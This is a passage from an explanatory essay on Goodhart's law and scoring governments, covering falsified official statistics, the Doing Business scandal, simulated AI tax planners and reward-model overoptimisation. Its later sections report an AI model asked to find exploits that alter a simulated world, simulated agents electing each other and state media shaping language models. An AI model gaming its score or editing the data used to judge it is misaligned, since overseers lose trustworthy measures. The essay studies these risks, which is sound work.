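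Neth also measures the loss in two ways. The *ideal* loss is the best achievable total minus the total that results from maximising the score. Here it is 3.0, so a government should be willing to give up as much as 3.0 in benefits to find out what flood defences are worth and optimise everything together. The *actual* loss is the drop from the starting total, which here is a drop of 2.6.

These results describe where optimisation ends but not how long it takes to get there. A minister might improve a score for a whole term in office without reaching the harmful stage.

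### When the score rewards a means

Adding flood defences to the score would fix the budget example, but adding an indicator can create a new problem if what it measures is valuable only as a means. In an example from *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025), reaching the real goal earns a large reward, and a faulty score also gives a twentieth of that reward for staying at an intermediate stage. The policy that scores best is to stay at the intermediate stage forever.

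Suppose a country has an emergency fund. Spending it in a crisis brings a benefit of 100, but the fund then takes fifty years to refill. A resilience score counts that benefit and also adds 5 for every year the fund is full. Even if there is always a crisis to spend it on, a government that uses the fund whenever it is full will average about 2 points a year, while one that never spends it will get 5 points a year and no real benefit.

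This is a particular danger for system metrics. If coherence, resilience and cooperation matter mainly because they help people live well later, a score that rewards them directly may lead an optimiser to keep building them up without ever using them to improve people's lives.

### The strong version of Goodhart's law

The machine-learning researcher Jascha Sohl-Dickstein makes a broader claim than Neth. He argues that when people optimise a proxy effectively enough, what it stands for becomes much worse than if they had done nothing. He calls this the strong version of Goodhart's law and bases it on *overfitting* in machine learning. A program trained on a fixed set of examples usually gets better at handling new ones at first, but with further training it may start to fit accidental features of its examples and do worse on new ones. Sohl-Dickstein thinks the same thing happens in schools,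 science and politics as institutions become more efficient.

In theory, this outcome is common but not inevitable. With regressional errors alone, the goal keeps rising, and in Kwa and colleagues' heavy-tailed case it falls back to the average but no further. It ends up below its starting point if Actual Balance holds, or if the largest errors occur where the goal is lowest. Sohl-Dickstein notes that very large AI models can often fit their training examples closely without doing worse on new ones. So a more powerful optimiser doesn't always do more harm, although he thinks it would be a terrible idea to rely on this when reforming institutions.

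### When optimising a proxy is harmless or useful

Raising a score doesn't harm the goods it leaves out if it doesn't use resources they need. A government that was wasting 10 of its 90 could spend that money on clinics without cutting spending on the flood defences. Improving one good can also improve another. If healthier children learn more, raising a score that counted only health would also improve education for a while.

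Choosing only the highest-scoring options can be very valuable when the options differ greatly and the measurement errors are modest. If most health programmes save one life for a given sum and a few save a hundred, a measurement that is usually within 20 per cent of the truth will identify those few. A government that rejected them out of caution would let people die who could have been saved. Majka and El-Mhamdi's summary of earlier work lists this combination, a heavy-tailed goal with light-tailed errors, as a case in which Goodhart's law does not apply.

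Weak optimisation is usually safer. A city that compares five bus timetables by average waiting time is unlikely to find one that scores well only because of a flaw in the measure. The danger grows with the number of options, how much they differ from past experience, and how much other people who can influence the figures stand to gain.

### Optimising less

One remedy is to stop when the score is good enough, which economists call *satisficing*. In the budget example, stopping at a score of 11.0 would give the best possible total, but stopping at 12.6 would leave the country worse off than at the start. The government can't see the last column of the table, so it can't choose the right threshold from the score alone. A high threshold also gives no protection against heavy-tailed errors, because Kwa and colleagues' theorem covers an agent that picks at random among all the options scoring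 above such a threshold.

Neth considers a variation in which the government stops when life seems to be getting worse. This requires less knowledge, because people may notice a decline without being able to measure it. But some damage appears late. For example, neglect of flood defences may not show until the next flood. Life may also get worse for unrelated reasons, such as a natural disaster, so the government could abandon a policy that was helping.

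A *quantiliser* chooses at random from the best options instead of taking the top one. Jessica Taylor proposed the idea in a paper announced in *New paper* (2015), a post by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies the safety of advanced AI. The post gives the example of an AI system that maximises its stock market winnings without regard to whether it causes a crash.

Suppose a government has a list of 10,000 policies of the kind governments normally adopt. One of them would be disastrous, but a flaw in the score ranks it first. A maximiser would certainly choose it, while a quantiliser that drew at random from the top tenth would choose it with a probability of one in 1,000. Drawing from the top tenth makes any option at most ten times as likely as it would be in a random draw from the whole list.

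This method gives a lower score on average than picking the top-scoring option. If scores follow a bell curve, the top tenth average about 1.75 standard deviations above the mean, while the best of 10,000 would typically be about 3.85 above. The method also protects against disasters only if they are rare among the listed options, and the protection weakens with repeated use. After a hundred separate decisions, each with a one in 1,000 risk of disaster, the chance of at least one disaster is almost 10 per cent. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) warns that satisficing and quantilisation carry a "significant performance cost" for AI systems and are unlikely to be cost-effective. A government might still accept a lower score for decisions it couldn't reverse.

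### Changing the objective

An optimiser can also allow for its score being wrong. In *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment*, Eckersley argues against giving AI systems a single fixed utility function, because such functions run into difficulty when there are several independent aims that can't be reduced to each other. In the budget example, suppose the optimiser thinks flood defences are equally likely to matter as much as clinics or not to matter at all. To maximise the expected total, it would spend 40, 40 and 10. The true total would be 15.8, much better than the 13.4 it would get by ignoring flood defences.

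If the optimiser gave flood defences only a 10 per cent chance of mattering, it would spend about 0.4 on them and the true total would be 14.1. Uncertainty therefore protects a good only to the extent that someone has thought of it and taken it seriously. It can also lead the optimiser to spend money on things that turn out not to matter.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell examine two other changes. The first prevents the optimiser from altering anything the score omits. With 49 reserved for flood defences, it could only divide the remaining 41 equally between clinics and schools, which would raise the true total from 16.0 to just under 16.1. This is safe but gives up most of the possible improvement. It also requires someone to know what the score omits and to check that those things stay the same.

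The second is to correct the score repeatedly. At each step, people identify the goods for which extra spending would help most and least, and let the optimiser trade only between those two. At the start of the budget example, an extra unit adds about 0.12 if spent on clinics and 0.07 if spent on flood defences, so money should move from flood defences to clinics. When both have 32.5, extra spending would help schools most. Repeating this leads to 30 for each, the best possible division.

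Neth objects that people use a proxy because they lack the knowledge this remedy requires. Even the first step requires the government to know what flood defences are worth. Using several proxies helps if their errors differ, but not with a good that none of them measures. Neth still accepts the broad lesson that changing a proxy over time can sometimes prevent harm.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's guarantee also requires that the optimiser change the world slowly enough for people to react, and that it not interfere with their attempts to change its score. Some indicators in the proposed UN dashboard lag by years, so an optimiser that adjusted policy every month could make dozens of changes before those indicators showed the effect of the first.

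## What governments did when they were judged by scores

Many governments have been judged by scores for decades, so researchers can check whether they behaved as Goodhart's law predicts. Some reported false figures or pressured the people who calculated the score. Others moved effort to whatever the score measured and neglected the rest. Many also made real improvements, sometimes while doing one of these things.

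### Growth figures and night-time light

A government that compiles its own GDP figures can exaggerate them. *How Much Should We Trust the Dictator's GDP Growth Estimates?* (Martinez, 2022) estimates how much autocracies do this by comparing official growth with the amount of light that satellites record at night. Light tends to increase with economic activity, and a government can't easily fake it. The data cover 184 countries from 1992 to 2013, according to the Becker Friedman Institute's summary of the same title.

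In simplified form, the method fits the equation

reported growth = (b + c × autocracy) × growth in light

Here b is the growth that democracies report for a given increase in light, and c is the extra growth that autocracies report for the same increase. If all governments were honest and light responded to growth in the same way everywhere, c would be zero. Martinez found that it was positive. Suppose democracies report 3 per cent growth when their light increases by 10 per cent. On Martinez's main estimate, autocracies with the same increase report about 35 per cent more growth, or roughly 4 per cent. If an economy grows by 2 per cent a year but its government reports 2.7 per cent, total reported growth after twenty years will be 70 per cent instead of 49.

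An earlier draft, Martinez's *How Much Should We Trust the Dictator's GDP Estimates?* (2017), tested whether growth in autocracies might produce less light because of differences in factors such as economic structure, urbanisation and electrification. None of these explained the gap. The gap was also larger in years of low growth, before elections and after a country became ineligible for foreign aid. Some aid goes only to countries below an income limit, so a government has a reason not to look rich until it has lost that aid. It is hard to see why the relationship between light and real growth would change at any of these times.

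The size of the exaggeration is less certain. Estimates are much smaller if the relationship between light and output can differ between countries. An average for all autocracies also doesn't show that any particular one is lying. Hunter Clark, Maxim Pinkovskiy and Xavier Sala-i-Martin (2020) used night-time light to weight various Chinese indicators, and concluded that China may have grown faster than its official figures indicate.

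In China, local figures have looked less reliable than national ones. According to a leaked American diplomatic cable from 2007, Li Keqiang, who then ran Liaoning province and later became prime minister, said that GDP figures were "for reference only" and that he preferred proxies such as electricity use. In 2017, Liaoning's governor admitted that the province's officials had fabricated fiscal data between 2011 and 2014.

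Defenders of GDP argue that it is hard to falsify because many parties record the same transactions. One firm's sale is another firm's purchase, and a country's exports appear in the customs records of the countries that buy them. Martinez's earlier draft supports this argument, because it found the gap only in parts of GDP that rely on government information and that few outsiders can verify. Wei Chen, Xilu Chen, Chang-Tai Hsieh and Zheng Song (2019) used value-added tax records to check China's accounts. They estimated that growth after 2008 was almost two percentage points below the official rate, which conflicts with the estimate from light.

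Most of the growth that autocracies report is still probably real. Even if they overstate growth by 35 per cent, about three quarters of what they report took place.

### Air pollution before and after automation

China's local governments used to run their own air quality monitors and report the results to their superiors. In 2012 the central government began replacing these with automated monitors that sent readings to it directly. Greenstone, He and colleagues (2022), in *Can Technology Solve the Principal-Agent Problem?*, compared reported levels of PM10, particles small enough to breathe in, just before and just after each switch. Cities automated on different days, so a change in weather or national policy could not easily explain a jump on all of those days.

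Across 654 such comparisons, reported PM10 immediately rose by 35 per cent and stayed higher. The American Economic Association notes that the estimated change was positive in more than 70 per cent of cities and statistically significant on its own in 33 of them, so the problem was not confined to a few places.

In the working-paper version, Greenstone and colleagues found more under-reporting in poorer cities and in cities with more pollution. New instruments might read higher than old ones, but it isn't obvious why that would matter more in poor cities. The false figures probably also harmed people's health. Online searches for face masks and air filters increased after automation, which suggests that residents would have protected themselves sooner if they had known how polluted the air was.

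### Doing Business

A government can also try to influence the organisation that scores it. The World Bank's *Doing Business* report ranked about 190 economies on how easy their regulations made it to run a small or medium-sized domestic firm. Governments had good reason to care about their rank. An outside review that the Bank commissioned (Alfaro, Auerbach and colleagues, *Doing Business*, 2021) cites a count of 681 lending projects, worth $15.5 billion, that used the index as a justification, an aim or a measure of progress.

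In October 2017 the Bank was about to publish a report in which China fell from 78th to 85th. Chinese officials had complained for months that the index did not reflect their reforms. The Bank was also asking its member countries for more capital, and expected China to play a key role. *Investigation of Data Irregularities in Doing Business 2018 and Doing Business 2020* (Machen, Jones and colleagues, 2021), written by lawyers the Bank hired, describes how senior managers and the Doing Business team considered one way after another to improve China's rank.

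| Option | China's rank | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Leave the data as calculated | 85 | A manager approved it for printing on 16 October |
| Add Hong Kong's data to China's | 70 | The Bank's chief executive ruled it out for political reasons |
| Use the better of Beijing and Shanghai instead of an average | Not stated | The team dropped it because other countries would rise too |
| Change three data points | 78 | The Bank published it on 31 October |

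The team looked for data points that were open to reasonable dispute and that it could change without affecting other countries. One concerned a Chinese law on secured loans, about which experts disagreed. The three changes raised China's score by less than one point out of 100, but that moved it seven places because many countries had similar scores. Such a ranking is tempting to manipulate because a few defensible judgements can produce a newsworthy change.

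The 2020 edition had similar problems. Machen and colleagues found that the team changed Saudi Arabia's data so that the country would overtake Jordan at the top of the list of most improved countries. The team also changed the United Arab Emirates' data because it had a similar tax system, but this did not affect its rank. Azerbaijan dropped off the list because the team left out three of its reforms. Saudi Arabia was paying the Bank for advice, partly on matters the index measured, so a better result would have made the advice look effective. According to BusinessWorld, an internal audit reported that managers had pressured nine of 15 staff to manipulate data in the two editions.

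The day after the lawyers submitted their report, the World Bank (2021) announced that it would discontinue the index.

People still dispute who was responsible. Kristalina Georgieva, the Bank's chief executive in 2017, had become head of the International Monetary Fund (IMF) by the time the report came out. In a statement published by the IMF (2021), she disagreed "fundamentally" with the report's findings about her role. Reuters reports that she denied pressing staff to change China's rank and rejected any link with the capital increase. According to Rappler, Shanta Devarajan, who helped oversee the 2018 edition, said he had never felt any pressure and that the lawyers had used only half of what he told them.

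The lawyers' evidence against Simeon Djankov, an adviser to Georgieva, is stronger. Djankov said he had no role in revising the 2018 report and was in London for most of the period. But emails showed that he was involved, and the Bank's access records showed him in its Washington offices. In *Recent Timeline for the Doing Business Scandal*, Romer names Devarajan among the people who contradicted Djankov.

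The IMF's board reviewed the matter and kept Georgieva. Kurtenbach (2021) reports in *IMF backs Kristalina Georgieva after report she had ranking data manipulated* that the board said its review "did not conclusively demonstrate" that she had played an improper role. Her part in the affair therefore remains uncertain, but an earlier review by the Bank had already documented the changes to the data. Machen and colleagues say they do not accuse Chinese officials of anything improper. The officials had only complained, at a time when the Bank needed their support.

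### Reforms that the ranking produced

The best case for such rankings also comes from Doing Business. Doshi, Kelley and Simmons argue in *The Power of Ranking* (2019) that the index pushed governments to reform by drawing the attention of voters, investors and rival countries. Vladimir Putin set a target of 20th place for Russia by 2018. More than 50 countries, including Malaysia, set up committees that used the index to plan reforms. Between 2007 and 2014, countries with such committees made 2.7 relevant reforms a year and rose 11 places on average, while the others made 1.2 and fell 13 places.

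Governments that wanted to reform anyway were probably more likely to set up a committee, so the committees may not have caused the whole difference. Doshi and colleagues also didn't know when each committee was created. But they have other evidence that the ranking itself mattered. When they varied the information they gave to professional investors, a country's rank affected how the investors judged opportunities there. States also cut the time and cost of starting a business after the Bank began publishing the ranks.

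Countries with committees gained about one place per reform, compared with about half a place for the rest. Doshi and colleagues take this as a sign that these governments chose reforms strategically. Reforms chosen this way can still help people. An entrepreneur who can register a company in three days instead of thirty benefits whatever the minister's motive.

It is less clear how much firms gained overall. The index mostly measured what the law required, not what firms experienced. Mary Hallward-Driemeier and Lant Pritchett (2011) compared it with the World Bank's own surveys of firms and found large differences. In some countries that ranked badly for construction permits, firms got permits faster than in countries that ranked well. Alfaro and colleagues cite a review which found that most policies to make registration easier for small businesses produced only a modest increase in registered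 firms, if any. They also report that some governments easily raised their rank by changing minor technical rules, and that others rejected sound advice from the Bank's experts because it conflicted with the index.

India rose from 142nd in the 2015 edition to 63rd in the 2020 edition. But the index covered only Delhi and Mumbai, so a reform there could raise India's rank even if nothing changed for the great majority of Indians.

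### Business Ready

The Bank's replacement is Business Ready, or B-READY. According to the World Bank's *More about us*, experts supply the information about regulations and public services, but most of the data on how these work in practice come from surveys of firms. Experts still cover procedures that few firms go through in a given year, such as insolvency. A result based on a survey of hundreds of firms is harder to alter than one colleague's reading of one law.

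The World Bank's *General Methodology* also promises public access to detailed data, so that outsiders can repeat the calculations. B-READY scores countries on separate topics and doesn't publish an overall ranking. Alfaro and colleagues had recommended dropping the overall ranking because the weights were arbitrary and the ranks invited interference. Dropping it probably reduces the pressure on staff, but may also reduce the pressure on governments to reform, since the ranking was what caught the attention of politicians and journalists.

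B-READY has hardly been tested yet. The World Bank's *Business Ready 2025* describes itself as an interim report on 101 economies, with fuller coverage planned for 2026.

### Growth and promotion in China

China's Communist Party chooses provincial and city leaders from above, and for decades it judged them partly on economic growth. Hongbin Li and Li-An Zhou (2005) found that between 1979 and 1995, provincial leaders whose economies grew faster were more likely to be promoted. But Victor Shih, Christopher Adolph and Mingxing Liu (2012) found that connections helped people rise in the Party's upper ranks and growth did not. Pierre Landry, Xiaobo Lü and Haiyan Duan (2018) found that growth mattered more for county leaders than for those above them.

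Supporters of the system argue that it turned thousands of officials into promoters of local business, who built roads and competed for investors. China's economy has grown enormously, and the satellite evidence confirms that most of the growth is real. Xianxiang Xu and Yuyun Liu (2017) also collected growth targets from dozens of economies and found that higher targets went with higher actual growth. But governments set higher targets when they expect faster growth, so it is hard to know how much extra output the targets produced.

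River pollution provides the clearest evidence of what officials neglected. In the mid-2000s, China's central government began to count certain pollutants when it evaluated local leaders. Matthew Kahn, Pei Li and Daxuan Zhao (2015) studied rivers at provincial borders, where leaders had little reason to act before the change because the dirty water flowed on to their neighbours. Levels of the counted pollutants fell, but heavy metals, which were not counted, stayed as high as before.

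Guojun He, Shaoda Wang and Bing Zhang (2020) found the same behaviour over much shorter distances. A water monitoring station records only pollution from upstream, so cleaning up a factory just downstream does not improve a city leader's score. Polluting factories just upstream of a station emitted at least 57 per cent less of the main targeted pollutant than those just downstream. The upstream factories were also at least 24 per cent less productive, which suggests that officials forced them to make costly changes. The water at the station was cleaner, so the target did some good, but the health of the river gave officials no reason to treat factories on either side of the station differently.

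### The National Civilised City title

Since 2005 China has also awarded the title of National Civilised City. A Party commission scores cities on many items, including public order, clean streets, volunteering and good manners, using documents, unannounced visits and surveys of residents. This score comes closer than most to measuring how coherent a community is. The commission awards the title about every three years and can take it away. The title brings prestige to local leaders, and many cities have paid their civil servants a bonus for winning it.

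Some effects seem beneficial. Jin Lu, Yanan Zhao and Yan Su (2020) compared cities that won the title with others, before and after the award, and found that industrial pollution fell more in the winning cities. But the commission chooses cities that are improving, so some of them might have become cleaner without the competition.

Chinese newspapers have often reported that, before inspections, some cities have cleared away street stalls, told small shops to close and sent civil servants out to pick up litter or direct pedestrians. These reports don't show how common such campaigns are. Hanming Fang, Chang Liu and Li-An Zhou (2020) studied a similar programme, which inspected whether Chinese counties provided nine years of schooling to all children. County spending on education rose sharply before the inspection and fell soon afterwards.

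The scoring of street stalls shows how an indicator of order can conflict with people's welfare. Removing vendors makes a pavement look tidier but deprives them of their income. In May 2020, after the pandemic had put many people out of work, the commission's office announced that it would not count street stalls against cities in that year's evaluation. Several cities then began to encourage stalls. Vendors had needed the income before the pandemic too, but officials had a reason to ignore that need when stalls lowered their city's score.

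### Which remedies have worked

Independent statistical offices have a good record when governments leave them alone. Greece understated its budget deficit for years. In 2010 it created a more independent office, which put the 2009 deficit at more than 15 per cent of GDP, about four times what the government had forecast early in 2009. The European Union's statisticians have accepted Greek figures since. But Greek prosecutors pursued the office's first head, Andreas Georgiou, for years, and in 2017 a court convicted him of breach of duty for publishing the deficit figures without his board's approval.

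A less independent body can still help if it doesn't share the local incentive to lie. China's provinces used to report GDP figures that added up to more than the national total. Since about 2019, the national statistics bureau has calculated provincial GDP itself. This removes the provinces' simplest way to exaggerate, but doesn't address any incentive the national government may have to do the same.

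Targets can also work well when officials cannot easily fake the measurements, as with automated sensors that are guarded against tampering. Sebastian Axbard and Zichen Deng (2024) found that automated monitoring made Chinese officials enforce pollution rules more strictly and reduced pollution overall. The effect was strongest where officials had career incentives and little room to manipulate the data. In 2016, however, environmental officials in Xi'an stuffed cotton into the monitors to lower the readings, and a court later sent them to prison.

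How well outside audits work depends on who pays the auditor. The best evidence comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat, which normally chose and paid their own pollution auditors. In an experiment by Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan (2013), some factories were instead assigned auditors at random. These auditors were paid from a central fund and knew that someone would recheck part of their work. They were 80 per cent less likely to falsely report that a factory met the legal limit, and the factories cut their pollution. Doing Business had several layers of internal review, but its staff still made the changes their managers wanted. The outside investigation took place more than three years after the Bank published the altered figures for China.

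A government can also keep one good indicator out of its reward scheme and use it to check the others. In the 1990s Texas rewarded and punished schools according to a state test, and scores rose quickly. Stephen Klein and colleagues (2000) found much smaller gains on a national test, which teachers had no reason to prepare for because it carried no rewards for Texan schools.

It can be hard to keep an indicator out of the reward scheme once people know their superiors watch it. After Li Keqiang's preference for electricity figures became public, investors and journalists began to use them to check China's GDP figures. In 2012 the New York Times reported that, according to energy executives, local officials were pressing power stations to hide how far electricity use had fallen.

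## AI systems that maximise a social score, and AI raters that can be gamed

Simulations are useful for studying AI systems that maximise a social score, because researchers can test policies in them without harming anyone. A language model that rates countries raises a different problem, because the governments it rates can influence the text it uses.

### The AI Economist

Zheng, Trott and colleagues (2021), in *The AI Economist*, describe Salesforce's simulated economy in detail. Four or ten workers move around a grid, gather wood and stone, trade them for coins and build houses, which earn more coins. Some workers earn more per house than others. Each run lasts ten tax years. At the start of each year a separate program, the planner, sets a tax rate for each income bracket, and the simulation divides the revenue equally among the workers. Workers and planner all learn by trial and error.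 The workers want more income after tax for less labour, and the planner wants a higher score:

score = equality × productivity

Productivity is the total number of coins the workers hold. Equality is 1 minus the Gini index, scaled to run from 0 (one worker has everything) to 1 (all have the same). With four workers, the product is the same as

score = 2 × poorest + 4/3 × second poorest + 2/3 × second richest + 0 × richest

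where each term stands for that worker's coins. An extra coin for the richest worker adds nothing. If the four hold 10, 20, 30 and 100 coins, the score is 66.7, and it would still be 66.7 if the richest lost 60 of them. The planner can't ignore the richest worker completely, because that worker pays taxes and buys the others' wood and stone. The score also leaves out how hard anyone works.

Zheng and colleagues compared the planner's taxes with those from a formula that the economist Emmanuel Saez published in 2001:

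tax rate = (1 − G) ÷ (1 − G + a × e)

This tax rate applies to the next coin someone earns at a given income. G is the value the government puts on an extra coin for people above that income, relative to an extra coin for the average person. The number a is larger when very high incomes are rarer, and e, the *elasticity*, measures how much less people earn when they keep a smaller share of their earnings. If G is 0 and a is 1.5, the rate is 57 per cent when e is 0.5 and 40 per cent when e is 1.

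In a simpler economy, where each worker only chooses how much to work, the planner's taxes closely matched the formula's. In the full simulation, the planner's score was 12 per cent higher than the formula's with four workers and 8.6 per cent higher with ten. An earlier paper, *The AI Economist* (2020), reported a gain of 16 per cent. In that paper, equality was 47 per cent higher and productivity 11 per cent lower than with no taxes, which makes their product about 31 per cent higher.

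The formula did worse in the full simulation partly because it assumes that one person's response to a tax doesn't affect anyone else. When the tax on high incomes rose, the most skilled builder bought less wood and stone. Prices fell, and the two least skilled workers earned less although their own tax rates had not changed.

### How simulated workers avoided tax

On average, the planner set its highest rates on incomes between 39 and 160 coins and lower rates just above and below. High earners learned to exploit such schedules by moving income from one year to another. Suppose the rate is 50 per cent on the first 100 coins and 10 per cent on the rest. A worker who earns 100 coins in each of two years pays 100 in total tax, but one who earns 200 in the first year and nothing in the second pays 60. Zheng and colleagues did not see this behaviour under a schedule modelled on American federal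 taxes. Those rates rise with income, so bunching income into one year would have increased the tax.

The planner still got the highest score, because it had learned alongside workers who were avoiding its taxes. But those workers could avoid taxes only in ways the simulation allowed, and they could not emigrate or hire an accountant. Zheng and colleagues say their results are not ready for use as real policy.

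### Votes as the objective

In the AI Economist, the researchers chose how much weight to give equality. At the AI company DeepMind, Koster, Balaguer and colleagues tried to avoid making that choice themselves by training a system to win votes (*Human-centered mechanism design with Democratic AI*, 2022).

Groups of four people played an investment game. In each round, one player received 10 coins and the other three each received the same amount, between 2 and 10. Players chose how much to put in a common fund, the fund grew by 60 per cent, and a redistribution rule divided it among them. The researchers trained neural networks to imitate earlier players, and the AI system then searched for the rule that won the most votes from these virtual players. New human players then played ten rounds under the AI's rule and ten under a rival rule, and voted for one of the two.

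| Rival rule | How it divides the fund | Votes for the AI's rule |
|---|---|---|
| Strict egalitarian | Equally | 66.2% |
| Libertarian | By the number of coins each player contributed | 60.8% |
| Liberal egalitarian | By the fraction of their own coins each player contributed | 54.5% |
| Human referees | As trained former players decided | 63.3% |
| "Rational" rule | As an AI system learned from virtual players who maximised their own returns | 57.2% |

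The winning rule mostly rewarded players for the fraction of their coins they contributed, but paid almost nothing to anyone who gave less than about half. It did not reliably outperform the liberal egalitarian rule when coins were most unequally distributed.

When players started with unequal amounts, the "rational" rule paid mainly the three poorer ones, who could outvote the richest. But the richest human players soon stopped contributing, and the poorer players lost out too. The objective was the same as before, so the rule failed because it relied on a wrong model of how people behave. A government that tested policies on simulated citizens would run the same risk.

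Koster and colleagues acknowledge that an AI system trained to win votes could favour a majority at the expense of a minority, and suggest building minority protections into the objective. They also reject "AI government", in which AI systems make policy without human intervention. Players in the game could judge a rule within minutes, but voters might wait decades to learn whether a pension reform had worked.

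### Language models as planners and citizens

More recent simulations use language models. *LLM Economist* (Karten, Li and colleagues, 2025) gave 100 copies of a small model different occupations and opinions, with incomes based on American census data. Another copy, the planner, proposed tax schedules. Its best schedule scored 93 per cent above the current American one, but a systematic search around that schedule found one that scored 114 per cent above. Across two versions of the simulation, the planner fell 10 to 35 per cent short of the benchmark. *TaxAgent* (2025) reports that a language-model planner beat Saez's formula in a different simulation, so the result seems to depend on the simulated economy and how researchers compute the benchmark.

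Karten and colleagues' score divides each worker's utility (a number for how well off the worker is, given income and effort) by their income before tax, then adds up the results. This is meant to give poorer workers more weight, but under the formula as written, a policy that makes people poorer can raise the score. For example, a worker with a utility of 100 and an income of 50 adds 2 to the score. If a tax discourages work so much that the worker's utility falls to 60 and their income to 25, they add 2.4.

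In another version, the workers elected the planner each year. When there were three workers, two of them repeatedly elected each other, though nobody had programmed them to, and the third was left about 25 per cent worse off.

*ADAGE* (2025) used a learning program rather than a language model, and found taxes that improved welfare. Welfare improved largely because households worked less, which would appear in GDP only as a loss.

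Kumar, Saito and colleagues (2026), in *Evolving Interpretable Constitutions for Multi-Agent Coordination*, optimised written rules for a society of six language-model agents who gathered materials for two building projects. The researchers' "Societal Stability Score" was

score = 0.5 × productivity + 0.3 × survival − 0.2 × conflict

Every ten turns the simulation eliminated whichever agent had contributed least, so at most two of the six could survive. The agents scored 0.249 when instructed to be helpful, harmless and honest. A language model then proposed changes to the rules and kept the most successful versions, eventually raising the score to 0.556. Productivity rose from 30 to 91 per cent, while survival stayed at 33 per cent.

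A society in which two thirds of the members die gets 93 per cent of the highest possible score, so the formula measures much less than "stability" usually means. Communication also fell from 62.2 to 0.9 per cent of the agents' actions. Silence was efficient in this game because most messages wasted a turn, but a human society run by the same score would lose communication that people value and the formula doesn't count.

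Rules that suit one situation can do harm in another. In *Internal vs. External*, Niranjani, Kumar and Tan (2026) used the same optimisation method on a public goods game in which the common pot grew by half. The optimised rules told agents to contribute all 10 of their tokens and to punish anyone who didn't. These rules scored about 0.47, compared with 0.38 for rules that the agents proposed and voted on themselves. The researchers then changed the game so that the pot shrank by a quarter, which meant that six agents who each contributed everything turned 60 tokens into 45. In this version, the optimised rules did worse than both the agents' own rules and no rules at all.

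The score for the optimised rules barely moved, from 0.470 to 0.477, so anyone watching only the score would have missed that the rules had started to destroy wealth. The agents adapted their own rules better because they could see how the game had changed, although in 30 trials across three games they never proposed punishing those who contributed too little.

An optimiser may also interfere with the measurement. In *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (2026), researchers asked Claude Opus 4.6 to look for ways to cheat in a game where apples grow only if someone cleans up waste. The model found five. Some altered the simulated world directly, and those that removed waste or created apples for everyone improved the measures of social welfare. The researchers had asked for exploits, so this doesn't show that the model would have cheated unprompted, but it is a good reason not to let a system that proposes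 policies also edit the data used to judge them.

*Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society* (2026) describes a simulated contest between models that exploit gaps in regulations and patches that close those gaps. The simulation uses rules fixed in advance because asking people or language models to directly judge the consequences for society gave inconsistent rewards.

### When the true score rises and then falls

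Developers often train a language model against a *reward model*, a second model that predicts which answers people would prefer. Its score is a proxy for those preferences, so too much training against it can make the answers worse.

Gao and colleagues measured this with a "gold" reward model in place of human judges. They used its verdicts to train other reward models, the proxies, optimised a language model against each proxy, and checked the results with the gold model. The proxy score kept rising. The gold score rose at first, reached a peak and then declined. For training by trial and error, the curve was

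gold score = d × (α − β × log d)

Here d measures how far the model's answers have moved from where they started (it is the square root of the KL divergence, a statistical distance). The constants α and β depend on the reward model. With α = 1 and β = 0.5, the gold score peaks at about 1.36 when d is 2.7, returns to zero when d is 7.4 and is −1.5 when d is 10. Whatever the constants, the gold score is back to zero when d is about 2.7 times its value at the peak. Larger reward models gave higher peaks.

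*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the same formula fits methods that train directly on people's preferences, without a separate reward model. Models were known to learn the flaw of writing longer answers, but correcting for length did not stop the decline and may have made it worse. Similarly, if a government closes one loophole in a score, officials could use others.

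The amount of preference data used to train a proxy also affects how far a model can move before the true score falls. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) points out that earlier research usually took the proxy as given and did not examine this effect.

### What carries over to a society

The shape of the curve probably carries over better than its numbers. In the earlier example of a budget that left out flood defences, the true total also rose and then fell. A more accurate measure should allow more improvement before the decline begins.

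However, a society has no gold score. Gao and colleagues could find the peak only because they had built the standard themselves. In the later research, the judge was usually GPT-4, which is another imperfect proxy for human opinion. A country also has no obvious equivalent of d, because two governments could change the same number of laws and move very different distances from past experience.

Developers can also return to an earlier version of a model when its answers get worse. A government can repeal a law, but it can't restore a forest or a ruined firm so easily. People also respond to policies in ways that a fixed reward model does not. Their responses could make the decline happen sooner or, if they object early enough, prevent it.

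### State media in training data

A government that wants a better rating from a language model could reform, or it could try to change the text the model learns from. Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) found in *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models* that state control of the media already affects models' answers, whether or not the governments intended it.

For a case study of China, the researchers searched a large public collection of training text for phrasing typical of state-coordinated media. According to Libero's *I media e la politica possono condizionare un'intelligenza artificiale?*, an Italian news report, they found such phrasing in 3.1 million documents, or about 1.64 per cent of the Chinese-language text. Among documents that mentioned political leaders or institutions, the share reached 23 per cent. Only a fairly small part of the matching text came from recognisable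 state media sites, and blogs and other websites had copied the rest.

The researchers then trained an openly available model further on such text. Its answers about Chinese politics became more favourable to the government, especially in Chinese. This is good evidence that the text caused the change, at least for that model. The team also compared commercial models' answers to the same political questions in Chinese and English. Rediff's *AI Chatbots Learn From State-Controlled Media* (2026) reports that human judges found the Chinese answer more favourable to the government over 75 per cent of the time.

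That percentage shows only the direction of the difference, since a slightly more favourable answer counts as much as a much more favourable one. In a comparison of 37 countries, models also described governments with tighter media control more favourably in the national language than in English, but this is only a correlation.

The effect on numerical ratings may be modest. Translating Songhori's requests into Chinese and other languages changed the country scores only slightly, though those models often reasoned in English.

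### Websites that models find when they search

Models that search the web can also pick up propaganda published after their training. In March 2025 NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, reported that ten leading chatbots repeated false claims from a pro-Kremlin network of websites in 33 per cent of their answers.

In *LLMs grooming or data voids?* (2025), Maxim Alyukov, Mykola Makhortykh and colleagues found much less of this. When they tested four chatbots, 5 per cent of answers repeated disinformation and 8 per cent referred to the network's sites, often with a warning. They found little sign that the network had manipulated the models, and concluded that chatbots cite such sites mainly when better sources are missing.

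The Global Disinformation Index's *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026) focused on topics with little or no mainstream coverage. Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large each repeated contested or false claims from Kremlin-aligned sites in about 70 per cent of 128 answers. The three audits used different questions, so their percentages don't conflict. None of the audits estimates how often an ordinary user would see such claims.

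Gaps in coverage are a serious problem for an index of countries. Thousands of independent articles discuss Norwegian politics, but a small dictatorship that jails its journalists may remove some of the evidence of its repression and leave a model with little except official sources.

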